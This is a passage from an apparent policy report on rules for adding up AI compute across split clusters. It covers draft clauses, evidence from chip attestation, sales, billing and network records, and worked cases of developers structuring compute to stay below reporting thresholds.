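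The second sentence covers consecutive rentals. A TPP-day is one unit of TPP available for one day, so a cluster exactly at the threshold supplies 48 billion TPP-days in 30 days. That is about 3 million H100-days, or roughly 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If a developer trains one model on 20,000 H100s rented from three providers in turn, for 60 days each, the job passes the limit around day 152, during the third rental.

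A developer that keeps the same 40,000 H100s on one job also passes the limit, after about 76 days. This is deliberate, because a rule that covered only developers that change providers would treat them more severely for the same amount of training. As a result, the clause covers some operators whose hardware never reaches the cluster threshold. In California, and in New York from January 2027, most of these operators will already be subject to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

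The 180-day period is based on how long training takes. Epoch AI's study of a training run across 23 sites assumed the run would last 100 days, so the period leaves room for a pause between stages. A job counts from its beginning, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by training slowly. It could wait more than 180 days between stages, but few companies would leave a valuable model unfinished for half a year to avoid a report. The authority should review the period if training runs become much longer.

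### Clause 4: counting without intent, punishing with it

> Anyone whose compute exceeds a tenth of the threshold must report their total and their sites to the authority. A provider must report each customer it supplies with more than that amount. These duties apply whatever the reasons for dividing the compute. A person who miscounts must correct the report and may have to pay a modest fine. A person who divides compute to avoid a report, and knowingly leaves part of it out of the total, commits an offence, even if they also had other reasons for dividing it.

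Suppose two companies each have 40,000 H100s split across three sites joined by fast private links. One split its chips because it ran out of electricity at its first site, and the other did so to avoid reporting. If the law covered only intentional evasion, an authority could act only against the second company, and only after finding evidence of intent, such as planning documents. By then the company could have finished several training runs. If the law instead counted the chips together regardless of intent, both companies would have to report at once, and the authority wouldn't need to find out why either had split them.

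If the rule ignores intent, the first company has to file a report although it did nothing to avoid one. That burden seems acceptable as long as crossing the threshold leads to a duty and not a punishment. The company does have a cluster of 120,000 chips, and the risks from training a model on it do not depend on the company's motives.

A rule that counts compute but creates no offence would be too weak, however, because an operator that expected only a modest fine might leave a site out of its report. In merger law, for example, Canon and Toshiba paid penalties of about 0.6% of the price of their deal. The most severe penalties should therefore apply to anyone who divides compute to avoid reporting and then conceals part of it.

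The main change from the structuring offence, which a bank customer can commit even if the bank reports every dollar, is that the draft requires concealment. A company that splits its cluster but reports the full total has broken no law under the draft, whatever its planning documents contain. This should prevent cases like the seizures of legally earned money from shop owners, which were based only on a pattern of deposits. The clause can also safely cover people with mixed motives, because nobody can commit the draft offence without filing a false or incomplete report.

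Providers, resellers and nominee owners may help with a split without sharing its purpose. The legislature could hold them to the standard in US export law, where, as Jones Day notes, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. A cloud company could not then use lack of proof as an excuse if it saw steady, heavy traffic between a customer's chips and another provider's data centre, and had been told that the customer had no other compute.

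### Clause 5: avoidance

> The authority shall disregard any corporate, contractual, technical or other arrangement that keeps a total below the threshold if the person still has the use of the compute and the arrangement would have little commercial or technical value without that effect. If the authority reasonably suspects such an arrangement, it may require anyone involved to provide information about it.

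Someone will find an arrangement that the other clauses do not cover, however carefully a legislature writes them. For example, a developer might fund two start-ups that are run by its former employees and have 60,000 H100s each. The start-ups train two halves of a model under separate contracts, and the developer has an option to buy both halves for a nominal sum. The developer owns no chips, controls neither company and has no right to use their hardware. An authority could still treat the 120,000 chips as the developer's if the arrangement had no sensible explanation other than avoiding the threshold.

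Article 13 of the DMA is the closest existing model in technology law. A company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. Doing so does not prevent the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. If the Commission suspects splitting, it can demand any information it considers necessary to find out.

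The article has two features worth copying. Its list of means is open, so a company cannot escape by inventing a method that the legislature did not name. Its second sentence lets the Commission apply the rules to the company despite the split, whereas a ban enforced only by a fine would leave the company outside them. The power to disregard avoidance devices in US merger law works in much the same way.

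The weak point for clusters is the phrase "in order to circumvent". Read literally, "no such practice" in the second sentence covers only splitting done for that purpose, so a company could argue that the Commission must first prove the company's motives. The Commission has less need to prove them because the annex joins services regardless of purpose, and Article 3(8) also allows designation through a market investigation. A compute authority might have no such alternative. Under the draft, the authority therefore considers what the arrangement would be worth without its effect on the count, which it can judge from contracts, prices and network plans.

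Two limits keep the clause from becoming a general power to penalise companies for being small. It applies only if the person still has the use of the compute, so it does not cover a developer that simply buys fewer chips. It also changes only the count, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the offence in Clause 4 to convict anyone.

### Objections to the draft

Vague terms could burden honest operators more than evasive ones, because honest operators spend money trying to comply. For example, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the 2026 export rule to be "onerous for companies to apply in practice" and advises them to document how they apply the definition of linked sites.

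The draft uses numbers where it can, including a mile, 100 Gbit/s, 180 days and 50%. Most operators could apply these without a lawyer's opinion. Where the draft has no number, the DMA's annex suggests a reasonable standard. Under the annex, a company must estimate its user numbers as closely as it can, explain its method, and say where the method might overcount or undercount. The Commission can ask for a different measure if it doubts the figures.

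A compute authority could likewise exempt an operator from any fine if the operator explained its method honestly and turned out to be wrong. The authority could also give binding answers in advance. The phrase "little commercial or technical value" would remain vague, but an operator with an ordinary business reason for its network would rarely need to worry about it.

The second objection is that a network test could group together all of a large cloud company's data centres. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the export rule can group sites through digital links as well as physical ones. The draft has the same problem, since large cloud companies have private links much faster than 100 Gbit/s.

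This does little harm for duties about location. A cloud company with 500,000 H100s needs an inventory of them anyway, and it may well exceed the threshold at a single site. For duties about training, Clause 1 excludes the chips the company rents to unrelated customers. If it rents out 450,000, the remaining 50,000 are below the threshold. A company that keeps 150,000 for itself across 20 linked sites would have to rebut the presumption or accept the duties.

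Some operators may respond by slowing their links or separating their networks, as Morrison Foerster suggests some should consider under the export rule. Separate networks are less efficient and make it harder to move work when a site fails. A legislature more concerned about these drawbacks than about undetected training could count distant sites together only when they share a training job. Enforcement would then depend on learning about the job in time.

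The reporting tier in Clause 4 raises the opposite worry, that the authority will receive more reports than it can use. The tier starts at a tenth of the threshold, which is 160 million TPP, or about 10,100 H100s. Few customers rent that many today, but the number of chips needed to reach a fixed TPP falls with each generation. About 2,960 B300s are enough, and they fit in 42 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. A fixed tier can fill up quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in training by 2017, and over 200 had by the time of the article.

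Raising the lower tier's threshold would make splitting easier, so it seems better to keep it low and require little information. The article describes a proposed US law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that took a similar approach to models. Developers of smaller models would have had to register and run benchmarks, while developers of the largest would have needed a safety plan and a permit. For clusters, the lower tier could require a one-page form listing the ultimate parent, the sites and the number of chips.

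The tier may also become more important as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that needs 101,000 H100s for a month today would need about 34,000 next year and 11,000 the year after, close to the lower tier. An authority with two years of reports would at least know who had clusters of that size.

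The authority would still have to update both numbers. A survey cited in the article found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, so the statute should require an annual review.

### Counting the training run instead

A legislature could avoid most of this drafting by setting a threshold on the total compute used to train a model, as the EU, California and New York have done for their main duties on developers. Such a threshold applies no matter how the developer divides the work among sites.

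*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes other advantages of counting runs. A developer can't easily use much less compute without getting a less capable model. An authority can also check a developer's total afterwards, because providers bill by the chip-hour.

But the method depends on somebody's records. The article notes that the industry has no standard way to measure and report training compute, and that companies might find "creative ways" to account for it. Billing records help only if the authority knows which providers to ask. Some researchers have therefore proposed monitoring compute use below the threshold too, so that authorities can notice when a developer splits a run or outsources part of it. This monitoring would need rules for adding up a customer's compute, much like those in the draft's first and fourth clauses.

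Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, shows how a strict limit on training runs depends on rules about clusters. He considers an agreement in which governments ban runs above a certain size. To enforce it, they would have to bring every cluster above some smaller size into monitored data centres. The ban would be unenforceable if distributed training let developers build a dangerous model from clusters that were each small enough to escape monitoring.

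Barnett lists several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the size at which monitoring begins, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might disguise them, or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies. An aggregation rule is less intrusive than any of these because it relies on operators and providers to report what they already know. It is also weaker, because an operator that has hidden its clusters will not report them.

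His argument is strongest for governments that want to be able to stop large training runs altogether. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring may be of little use where the law relies mainly on liability or on companies' reports about their own safety measures. A legislature that only wants developers to test and document their largest models could therefore audit billing records instead of setting a cluster threshold.

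Even when a threshold on training runs is well enforced, a cluster rule adds earlier warning and coverage of compute used after training. A cluster takes months to build and connect, so a report on it can reach the authority before any training starts, whereas an authority that counts operations can confirm the total only as they accumulate. After training, an operator can run many copies of the model, which together can use more compute than training did. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that could automate AI research, because they could speed up progress without any new training run above the limit.

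The second advantage is limited because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. A threshold of 101,000 H100s would cover an operator that ran thousands of copies at once, but not one that ran a single copy of a dangerous model. Counting training compute or the chips in a cluster would not be enough in that case, so the legislature would need rules on who may hold the model.

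## What attestation and other records can prove about a split cluster

To apply the draft rule, an authority must establish six facts about a group of sites: how many AI chips they hold and of what type, where the chips are, how the sites are connected, who owns the chips, who uses them, and whether chips at different sites worked on the same training job. Signed evidence from the chips can prove the number and type of the chips that produce it, but it is weak evidence for the other five facts. The authority therefore also needs records from manufacturers, network companies, compute providers and company registers.

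*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. The scale starts with methods that operators could deploy now, followed by those that need near-term engineering, those that need further research, and those that are speculative. The ratings are based on a review of published work, not new tests. The table uses these ratings where they apply.

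| Fact | Record that could establish it | Who holds it | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Signed reports from the chips | Operator and manufacturer | On the market for recent Nvidia chips |
| Number and type of chips | Sales records | Manufacturers and resellers | In use, but often only for the first buyer |
| Location | Inspections and network-delay measurements | Inspectors, operator and manufacturer | Inspections in use, delay measurements at an early stage |
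| Network connection | Fibre contracts, network settings and traffic logs | Operator, provider and network company | In use, but with no standard way to report them |
| Owner | Company registers, purchase contracts and leases | Registries, owner and lessor | In use |
| User | Billing records and customer checks | Compute provider | Billing in use, checks across providers still to come |
| Shared job | Scheduling logs, traffic between sites and analysis of workloads | Operator and provider | Usable if the operator cooperates, unproven otherwise |

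### How a chip produces a signed report

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for GPU owners and tenants, shows how attestation works in practice. According to NVIDIA (2026), which made the service generally available in May, the operator installs a small program called an agent on each machine. The agent requests measurements of each GPU's current state. A measurement is typically a digital fingerprint of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, and changes if anyone alters that software. The GPU signs the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.

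The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which passes or fails them by comparing them with reference values that Nvidia creates with each firmware version. Nvidia repeats the check daily or whenever the operator asks. In such systems, the verifier usually includes a new random number in each request so that nobody can present an old report as a new one. A pass means that a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware answered the request. It does not show who owns or rents the GPU, or what it is computing.

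The service covers H100s but can attest only chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An operator with 120,000 H100s could therefore list them all in the inventory, but the service would not provide signed proof that they are genuine. It would provide that proof for B300s, which are Blackwell chips.

An authority that relies on the pass or fail result also has to trust Nvidia, which sells the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about the company's compliance with export controls. An authority could depend less on Nvidia by collecting the signed measurements and checking them itself, but it would still need Nvidia's reference values. It would need a similar arrangement with every other chip maker.

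### From single chips to a total for several sites

Because each GPU signs its attestation report with its own key, an authority can use the reports as a list of individual chips. It would ask for a new report from every chip at a site within a short period, remove duplicates, and multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's TPP. Chips that fail the check should stay on the list as unverified until someone inspects them, because a GPU with out-of-date firmware might fail but still work for training a model.

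Suppose a company has 12,000 B300s at each of three sites. Each site has 648 million TPP, below the draft's threshold of 1.6 billion, but together they have 1.94 billion. The authority should merge the sites' lists of chips instead of adding their totals. If the company moved 1,000 chips from one site to another between the two sites' reports, the totals would add up to 37,000 chips, while the merged list would still contain 36,000. Merging also prevents double counting when a data centre owner and the cloud company that leases its chips both report them.

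Fleet Intelligence already shows an operator all its enrolled GPUs across data centres and clouds, grouped by "compute zone". According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* documentation page, the operator names the zone when it enrols a machine. The signature proves that the chip is genuine, but the zone name is only the operator's claim. A wrong name does not affect the group's total under Clause 1. It could affect whether the sites count as one cluster under Clause 2, because that clause depends partly on distance.

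### Chips that do not report

Attestation can prove that a chip is present, but it cannot by itself prove that no other hardware is linked to it, because a signed report is evidence only about the chip that produced it. Suppose a company reports 29,000 B300s, which have about 1.57 billion TPP, just under the threshold. Every signature could be valid even if the company had another 5,000 chips on the same network, because a machine appears in Nvidia's inventory only after the operator installs the agent and enrols it. Stronger signatures or more frequent reports would not reveal the unenrolled chips.

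Fleet Intelligence also collects network readings, which might reveal a connection the operator had not declared. But a machine normally connects to a switch, which passes data on to many other machines, and the machine's own readings do not show everything beyond the switch.

The authority can narrow the gap by checking the chips' reports against an independent total, such as the site's electricity use. Suppose each B300 accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A site that reports 12,000 chips should then use about 24 megawatts. If the meter shows 25 megawatts, little power is left for undeclared chips. If it shows 40, the extra 16 megawatts could be powering another 8,000 chips or other kinds of computers. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for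 detecting training this way.

A meter reading covers only one site, and the company might have others. Infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, according to Ansari, but they do not show who is using the machines inside. The draft therefore also requires a report from the company. The company can confirm that a list is complete, which a chip cannot do, and Clause 4 makes the company accountable for anything it leaves out.

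### What sales records add

Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, so an authority could compare their records with the signed reports. If Nvidia had sold a company 34,000 B300s and the signed reports covered only 29,000, the authority could ask the company about the other 5,000. They might be in storage, broken, resold or running without the agent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already requires companies to report how many chips such as the H200 they have shipped to customers in the United States if they want easier licensing terms for exporting those chips to China. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. These reports give BIS a national total for each product, but an aggregation rule would need figures for each buyer.

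Even complete sales records may not show where chips are now. In 2026 Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A legislature could require sellers to record each chip's next owner, but the register would depend on sellers reporting honestly.

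Nvidia also counts chips at customers' sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted every GPU deployed by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Such a count shows where the chips were on the day of the visit, but not who was using them remotely.

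### Location and the Chip Security Act

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, so a reply that arrives 2 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within about 200 km of the server. Slow equipment and indirect routes can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method can therefore show that a chip is in a particular region, but it is too coarse to show whether two halls are within a mile of each other, as Clause 2 requires. The authority would need street addresses and inspections to establish that.

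Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from network delays and other readings, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence. They will use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

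The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must let authorities verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

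Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options for tracking chips under the bill: inspections, location signals from the chips, and company attestations. An attestation here is a company's statement, not signed evidence from hardware. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. This seems right, since an inspection the operator expects proves little about the rest of the year.

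The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements for location signals "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement them, though they never put this in writing.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence legislation. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that legislation every year for half a century. Even if the Act passes, it will only partly help with aggregation. It applies to chips abroad, so it would not reveal a cluster split among sites in the United States. It is also designed to detect chips that have reached a forbidden country, which is much simpler than determining whether two permitted sites are working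 together.

### Owners, tenants and customers

A GPU's signed report does not show who owns the chip, because it is the same whether the operator bought the chip, leases it or holds it for someone else. The authority needs company registers and shareholder agreements to identify the ultimate parent, and leases to find out who has a right to use the chips. An October 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq says data centre operators should know which GPUs they host, who owns and accesses them, and for what purposes. An operator that only provides space and power may have to get this information from its tenants and their subtenants.

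For rented chips, the compute provider is the best source of evidence. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposed that US providers verify the identity of any customer whose use exceeds 10^26 operations, including its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it) and key staff. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Heim and Egan expected this to affect few customers because they estimated that renting the compute for a run of that size would cost at least $350 million.

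Those warning levels would miss some divided runs. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations equally among three providers, each provider sees only 33% of the threshold and no warning goes off. Heim and Egan recommended that providers also share information about customers who are approaching the threshold, but none of these three would have noticed the customer. They also proposed that the government collect totals by region every six months, which might reveal an unusual rise in smaller rentals without identifying the customer. The draft's lower reporting tier, at a tenth of the threshold, would reveal each provider's share if the developer rented the chips at the same time.

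The United States has adopted parts of the idea since 2023, but only in export control. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for rules requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained large models. In May 2025, BIS warned that providers could be penalized for giving access to advanced chips when they know, or have reason to know, that a company based in China or certain other countries will train models on them, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

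Under the January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, the recipient must check its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The November 2026 rule gives data centres elsewhere a reason to check their customers too, because a supplier must treat missing information about those customers as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead.

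None of these measures requires providers to report how much compute an American developer rents, or requires anyone to add up a developer's rentals across providers. Ansari rates customer checks as a near-term method because each provider can carry them out fairly easily but coordination among providers is still missing.

### Evidence that sites shared a job

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI, considered how providers could recognise a divided training run. They looked at runs divided into successive stages, runs divided among sites that train at the same time, and training disguised as some other kind of work. Their proposal depends on five assumptions:

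- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training;
- providers can record each job's size, speed and network use without seeing the customer's data;
- providers can verify who their customers are;
- providers can report large jobs to each other or to a central body;
- developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The method first checks each job against limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as potential training if it exceeds any one of them. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations at this stage, which is about what 1,000 H100s perform in 30 days at 40% utilisation. They set it so low because many small jobs can add up to a large one.

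The method then adds up the compute from each customer's suspected training jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran simultaneously and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist tested the method by reasoning through scenarios, without running it on real or simulated jobs. They concluded that detection is probably feasible. Training split into successive stages adds up to the same total computation as a single run, and disguising a job can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Simultaneous jobs can usually be detected from the data they exchange.

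A rough calculation supports the last point. The trillion-parameter model used to explain Clause 2 takes up 2 terabytes. Two sites that exchanged a full copy after every five-second step would each send about a million terabytes in 30 days. With a low-communication method that exchanged copies only once every 500 steps, each would still send about 2,000 terabytes, at regular intervals. A provider could easily notice that traffic, but could not tell from the amount alone whether it came from training or from something else, such as copying a large video archive.

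The method fails if the pieces can train almost independently. One possible example is a model made up of "experts", separate parts that developers could train apart and combine later. Traffic records would not then connect the sites, and Seferis and Fist say that evidence from the hardware might be needed. A site that only generates training data from a fixed copy of a model may also send out little more than text. Clause 2 counts such a site as part of the job, but the authority would probably need scheduling logs or other job records to prove that it was.

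The method also optimistically assumes that fewer than ten providers matter, which is less certain as neoclouds grow. It does not cover developers who own their chips, and because it adds up jobs by customer, it depends on customer checks to connect accounts that belong to the same group. It is meant to err on the side of inspection, so it would flag many harmless customers. At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in three years, so a speed limit based on that period would affect customers far below the draft's reporting tier of about 10,100 H100s.

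Existing tools for recognising training are promising but have similar weaknesses. Ansari cites programs called classifiers that used patterns in jobs' power and network use to identify AI training, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Because frontier training is rare, even that accuracy could produce more false alarms than real cases. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were frontier runs, and the classifier misjudged 5% of frontier runs and 5% of other jobs, it would find 19 frontier runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised jobs, and they become less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

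Future chips might count their own operations in a way their owners could not alter. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to prove anything to an outsider. Ansari cites one estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. A meter would show how much work a chip had done, but the authority would still need other evidence that two chips had worked on the same model.

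### Confidential reports to a single body

Customers do not want competitors to know how much compute they rent, and providers do not want to reveal who their customers are. Some providers also sell confidential computing services that make it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running. These providers can still see chip-hours, which is one reason Heim and Egan prefer simple totals to inspecting customers' software or data.

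Two proposed methods would let providers share information about their customers. In the first, private set intersection, providers use cryptography to compare their customer lists and learn only which names appear on more than one. This limits what each provider reveals, but it finds only names that match, so two subsidiaries of one developer would look like unrelated customers unless the providers also listed the ultimate parent company. In the second, providers would report to the government and receive nothing back, which would also reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law by exchanging commercial information with competitors.

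An aggregation rule works better when providers report to a single authority, because it can add up amounts as well as match names. The authority could give each corporate group one identification number. For every customer above the reporting tier, a provider would send the group's number, the TPP supplied at each site, the dates, and the total traffic to other sites. The developer would separately report its own total, and the authority would compare it with the providers' reports, much as a financial bureau can compare suspicious-activity reports from different banks.

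Suppose three providers each report that the same group rents 10,000 B300s. Each rental is 540 million TPP, about a third of the threshold, but the total is 1.62 billion. The authority would know that the group had exceeded the threshold in total, and no provider would learn of the other two. The authority would still have to decide whether the three sites formed one cluster, so it would next examine the traffic totals and ask the developer what connected the sites.

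Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers to protect privacy, but all providers would have to use the same identifiers, or the authority could not add up the reports. Someone therefore has to hold the list that connects identifiers to names. That list, together with the location of every large cluster in a country, would be valuable to spies and thieves. The authority could reduce the risk by keeping the names separate from the totals and leaving the detailed lists of attested chips with operators until it needed them for a particular case.

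A national body can require reports only from providers within its jurisdiction. Seferis and Fist see this as the main obstacle to their proposal, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Until they do, an authority may have to rely solely on the developer's own report for chips rented from a foreign provider.

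## Applying the rule to six cases

The same chips can be above or below a threshold depending on how an authority adds them up. In these cases, the ownership test uses the 50% standard for control from US merger law, the site test adds together chips within a mile of each other, and the use test counts all the chips available to one customer. The stricter version of the functional-link test requires sites to have worked on the same job, while the looser version requires only a fast private link between them.

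Cases 1 to 5 use a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s and H100s rated at 989 trillion operations per second, so about 101,000 chips reach the threshold. Case 6 uses the limit in the November 2026 export rule. In all six cases, separate sites are several miles apart.

### Case 1: one model trained on four linked sites

A developer owns four data centres with 30,000 H100s each and trains one model on all of them over private fibre.

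30,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.97 × 10^19 FLOP/s per site

4 × 2.97 × 10^19 = 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s together

Under the site test there are four clusters, each at about 30% of the threshold. Every other test combines them, for a total of about 120%. The combined figure is right because the chips work as a single cluster.

WhiteFiber, which linked two sites 52 miles apart, now sells this kind of arrangement to businesses. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the two sites appear to customers as one logical cluster. Another company, QTS, runs both data centres, and the link uses 12 strands of dark fibre (optical cable that the customer equips itself) from a third, Zayo. An authority that looked up who runs each building would find QTS but learn nothing about the cluster. The fibre contract would be more useful, since it should identify both ends of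 the link.

The training time could reveal an undercount in case 1. At 40% utilisation, one site needs 97 days to perform 10^26 operations, while all four together need about 24. If the developer said it finished such a run in 25 days on one site, that site would have had to run at 156% of its rated peak, which is impossible. Scheduling logs that list the same job at all four sites would confirm the undercount.

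The case also exposes a gap in the draft rule, which refers to private links "between" sites but doesn't specify whether a chain of links is enough. Suppose the links run from site A to B, B to C and C to D, and the authority has found the fibre but doesn't yet know about the training job. If it can add to a site's total only the sites directly linked to it, the largest total is B plus its two neighbours, with 90,000 chips, or 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 covered chains by counting machines that were transitively connected, and the draft should do the same.

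### Case 2: the same four sites without a shared job

Now suppose the developer rents each of the four sites to a different, unrelated company. The ownership test still gives 1.19 × 10^20. The looser functional-link test gives the same total because fibre still connects the sites. The use test gives 2.97 × 10^19 for each tenant, and no job has run on more than 30,000 chips.

The higher total is right for a duty to report where chips are, but too high for a duty to test or secure models, because no tenant can train on more than one site. The draft avoids this error by counting rented chips toward the tenants' totals.

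The case is harder if the developer keeps all four sites and uses each to run its own chatbot for a different region. The people asking the chatbot questions do not decide what the chips run, so the use test attributes all 120,000 chips to the developer. The owner, user, chips and links are then the same as in case 1. Only the jobs differ, so an authority needs evidence of what the chips have been running to tell the two cases apart.

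The network equipment is weak evidence of training across sites, because an operator could also use it to move users' requests away from a busy site. Tom's Hardware describes a new category of "scale-across" networks, which join buildings, campuses or whole regions, and reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical links for them.

The amount of traffic is more informative. If the developer sends each site a new copy of a 2-terabyte model every week, each site receives about 9 terabytes in 30 days. Training a model of that size across the sites would require each site to send about 2,000 terabytes, even with the low-communication method from the earlier example. Scheduling logs could then confirm that the authority had counted too much by showing that no job in the past 180 days had used more than one site.

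Logs cover only the past, so the draft also requires an enforceable limit on joint training. A cap of 1 Gbit/s on the links might be practical. Copying the model each week would take about 4.4 hours, which should hardly disturb a chatbot. But in the low-communication example, the sites exchange a full copy every 2,500 seconds, and under the cap each exchange would take 16,000 seconds. Even if the developer compressed the data to a quarter of its size, an exchange would still take 4,000 seconds. The cap would slow joint training but not make it impossible, so the authority would still need to check the logs from time to time.

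### Case 3: 40,000 chips from each of three clouds

A developer rents 40,000 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies. It trains one model on all 120,000 chips, using a low-communication method over ordinary internet connections.

40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s per provider

3 × 3.96 × 10^19 = 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s together

The developer owns no chips, so the ownership test gives it a total of zero. The site test counts three separate clusters, each below the threshold. The looser functional-link test gives the same result, because the developer has no private links between the clusters. Only the use test and the shared-job test give the correct total.

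An authority could discover the undercount from the reports the draft requires. If the developer had declared only one of the rentals, the providers' reports would add up to three times the developer's own figure. A reseller could hide the developer's link to the rentals, because the provider might list the reseller as its customer. Providers therefore need to report who will use the chips.

Billing records can establish the total of 120,000, but under the draft the three groups of chips are one cluster only if they have shared a training job. To prove that, the authority would need scheduling logs from the developer, or traffic records showing that all three groups exchange large amounts of data at the same regular intervals. If the job used every chip continuously, it would also exceed the draft's separate limit on a single training job after about 25 days.

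The use test can count too much when a company changes providers. Suppose a company rents 60,000 H100s from each of two clouds for a month while it moves its systems from one to the other. It has the use of 120,000 chips but needs only 60,000. If it leases a private link to copy its data, the draft presumes that the two groups are one cluster and keeps the higher figure on record for 180 days. Billing records showing that use fell at the old provider as it rose at the new one would support the company's explanation, but job records would have to show that the two groups had never trained a model together.

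### Case 4: a special-purpose company owns the site

A developer that does not want to pay for a large data centre up front can bring in investors through a special-purpose company that exists only to own the project. The investors hold most of the shares, while the developer holds the rest and rents the whole site. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which it is developing with the investment firm Blue Owl, appears to follow this pattern. The case here uses hypothetical figures and terms, so applying the rule to Hyperion would require its actual lease and ownership agreements.

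Suppose the site has 120,000 H100s and the developer, which owns 20% of the special-purpose company, trains one model there. All the chips are in one place, so the cluster's capacity is clearly 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but the tests differ on whose cluster it is.

The owner of a data centre may not own the chips inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed for up to five separate roles in its AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded. According to Mondaq, different companies might own the building, provide its physical security, own the computing equipment, secure the computer systems, and have access to the compute.

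If the special-purpose company owns only the building and the developer installed its own chips, the ownership and use tests both attribute 120,000 chips to the developer. An authority would get this wrong only if it looked up who owns the building instead of who owns the chips.

If the special-purpose company also owns the chips, the ownership and use tests produce different totals. With 20% of the shares, the developer is below the 50% line, so its total under the ownership test is zero. An investment firm with the other 80% would be assigned all 120,000 chips. Dividing the chips in proportion to the shares would give the developer 24,000, or 2.37 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is a poor measure of what it can do, because the developer, as sole tenant, can use every chip. The use test assigns all 120,000 to the developer.

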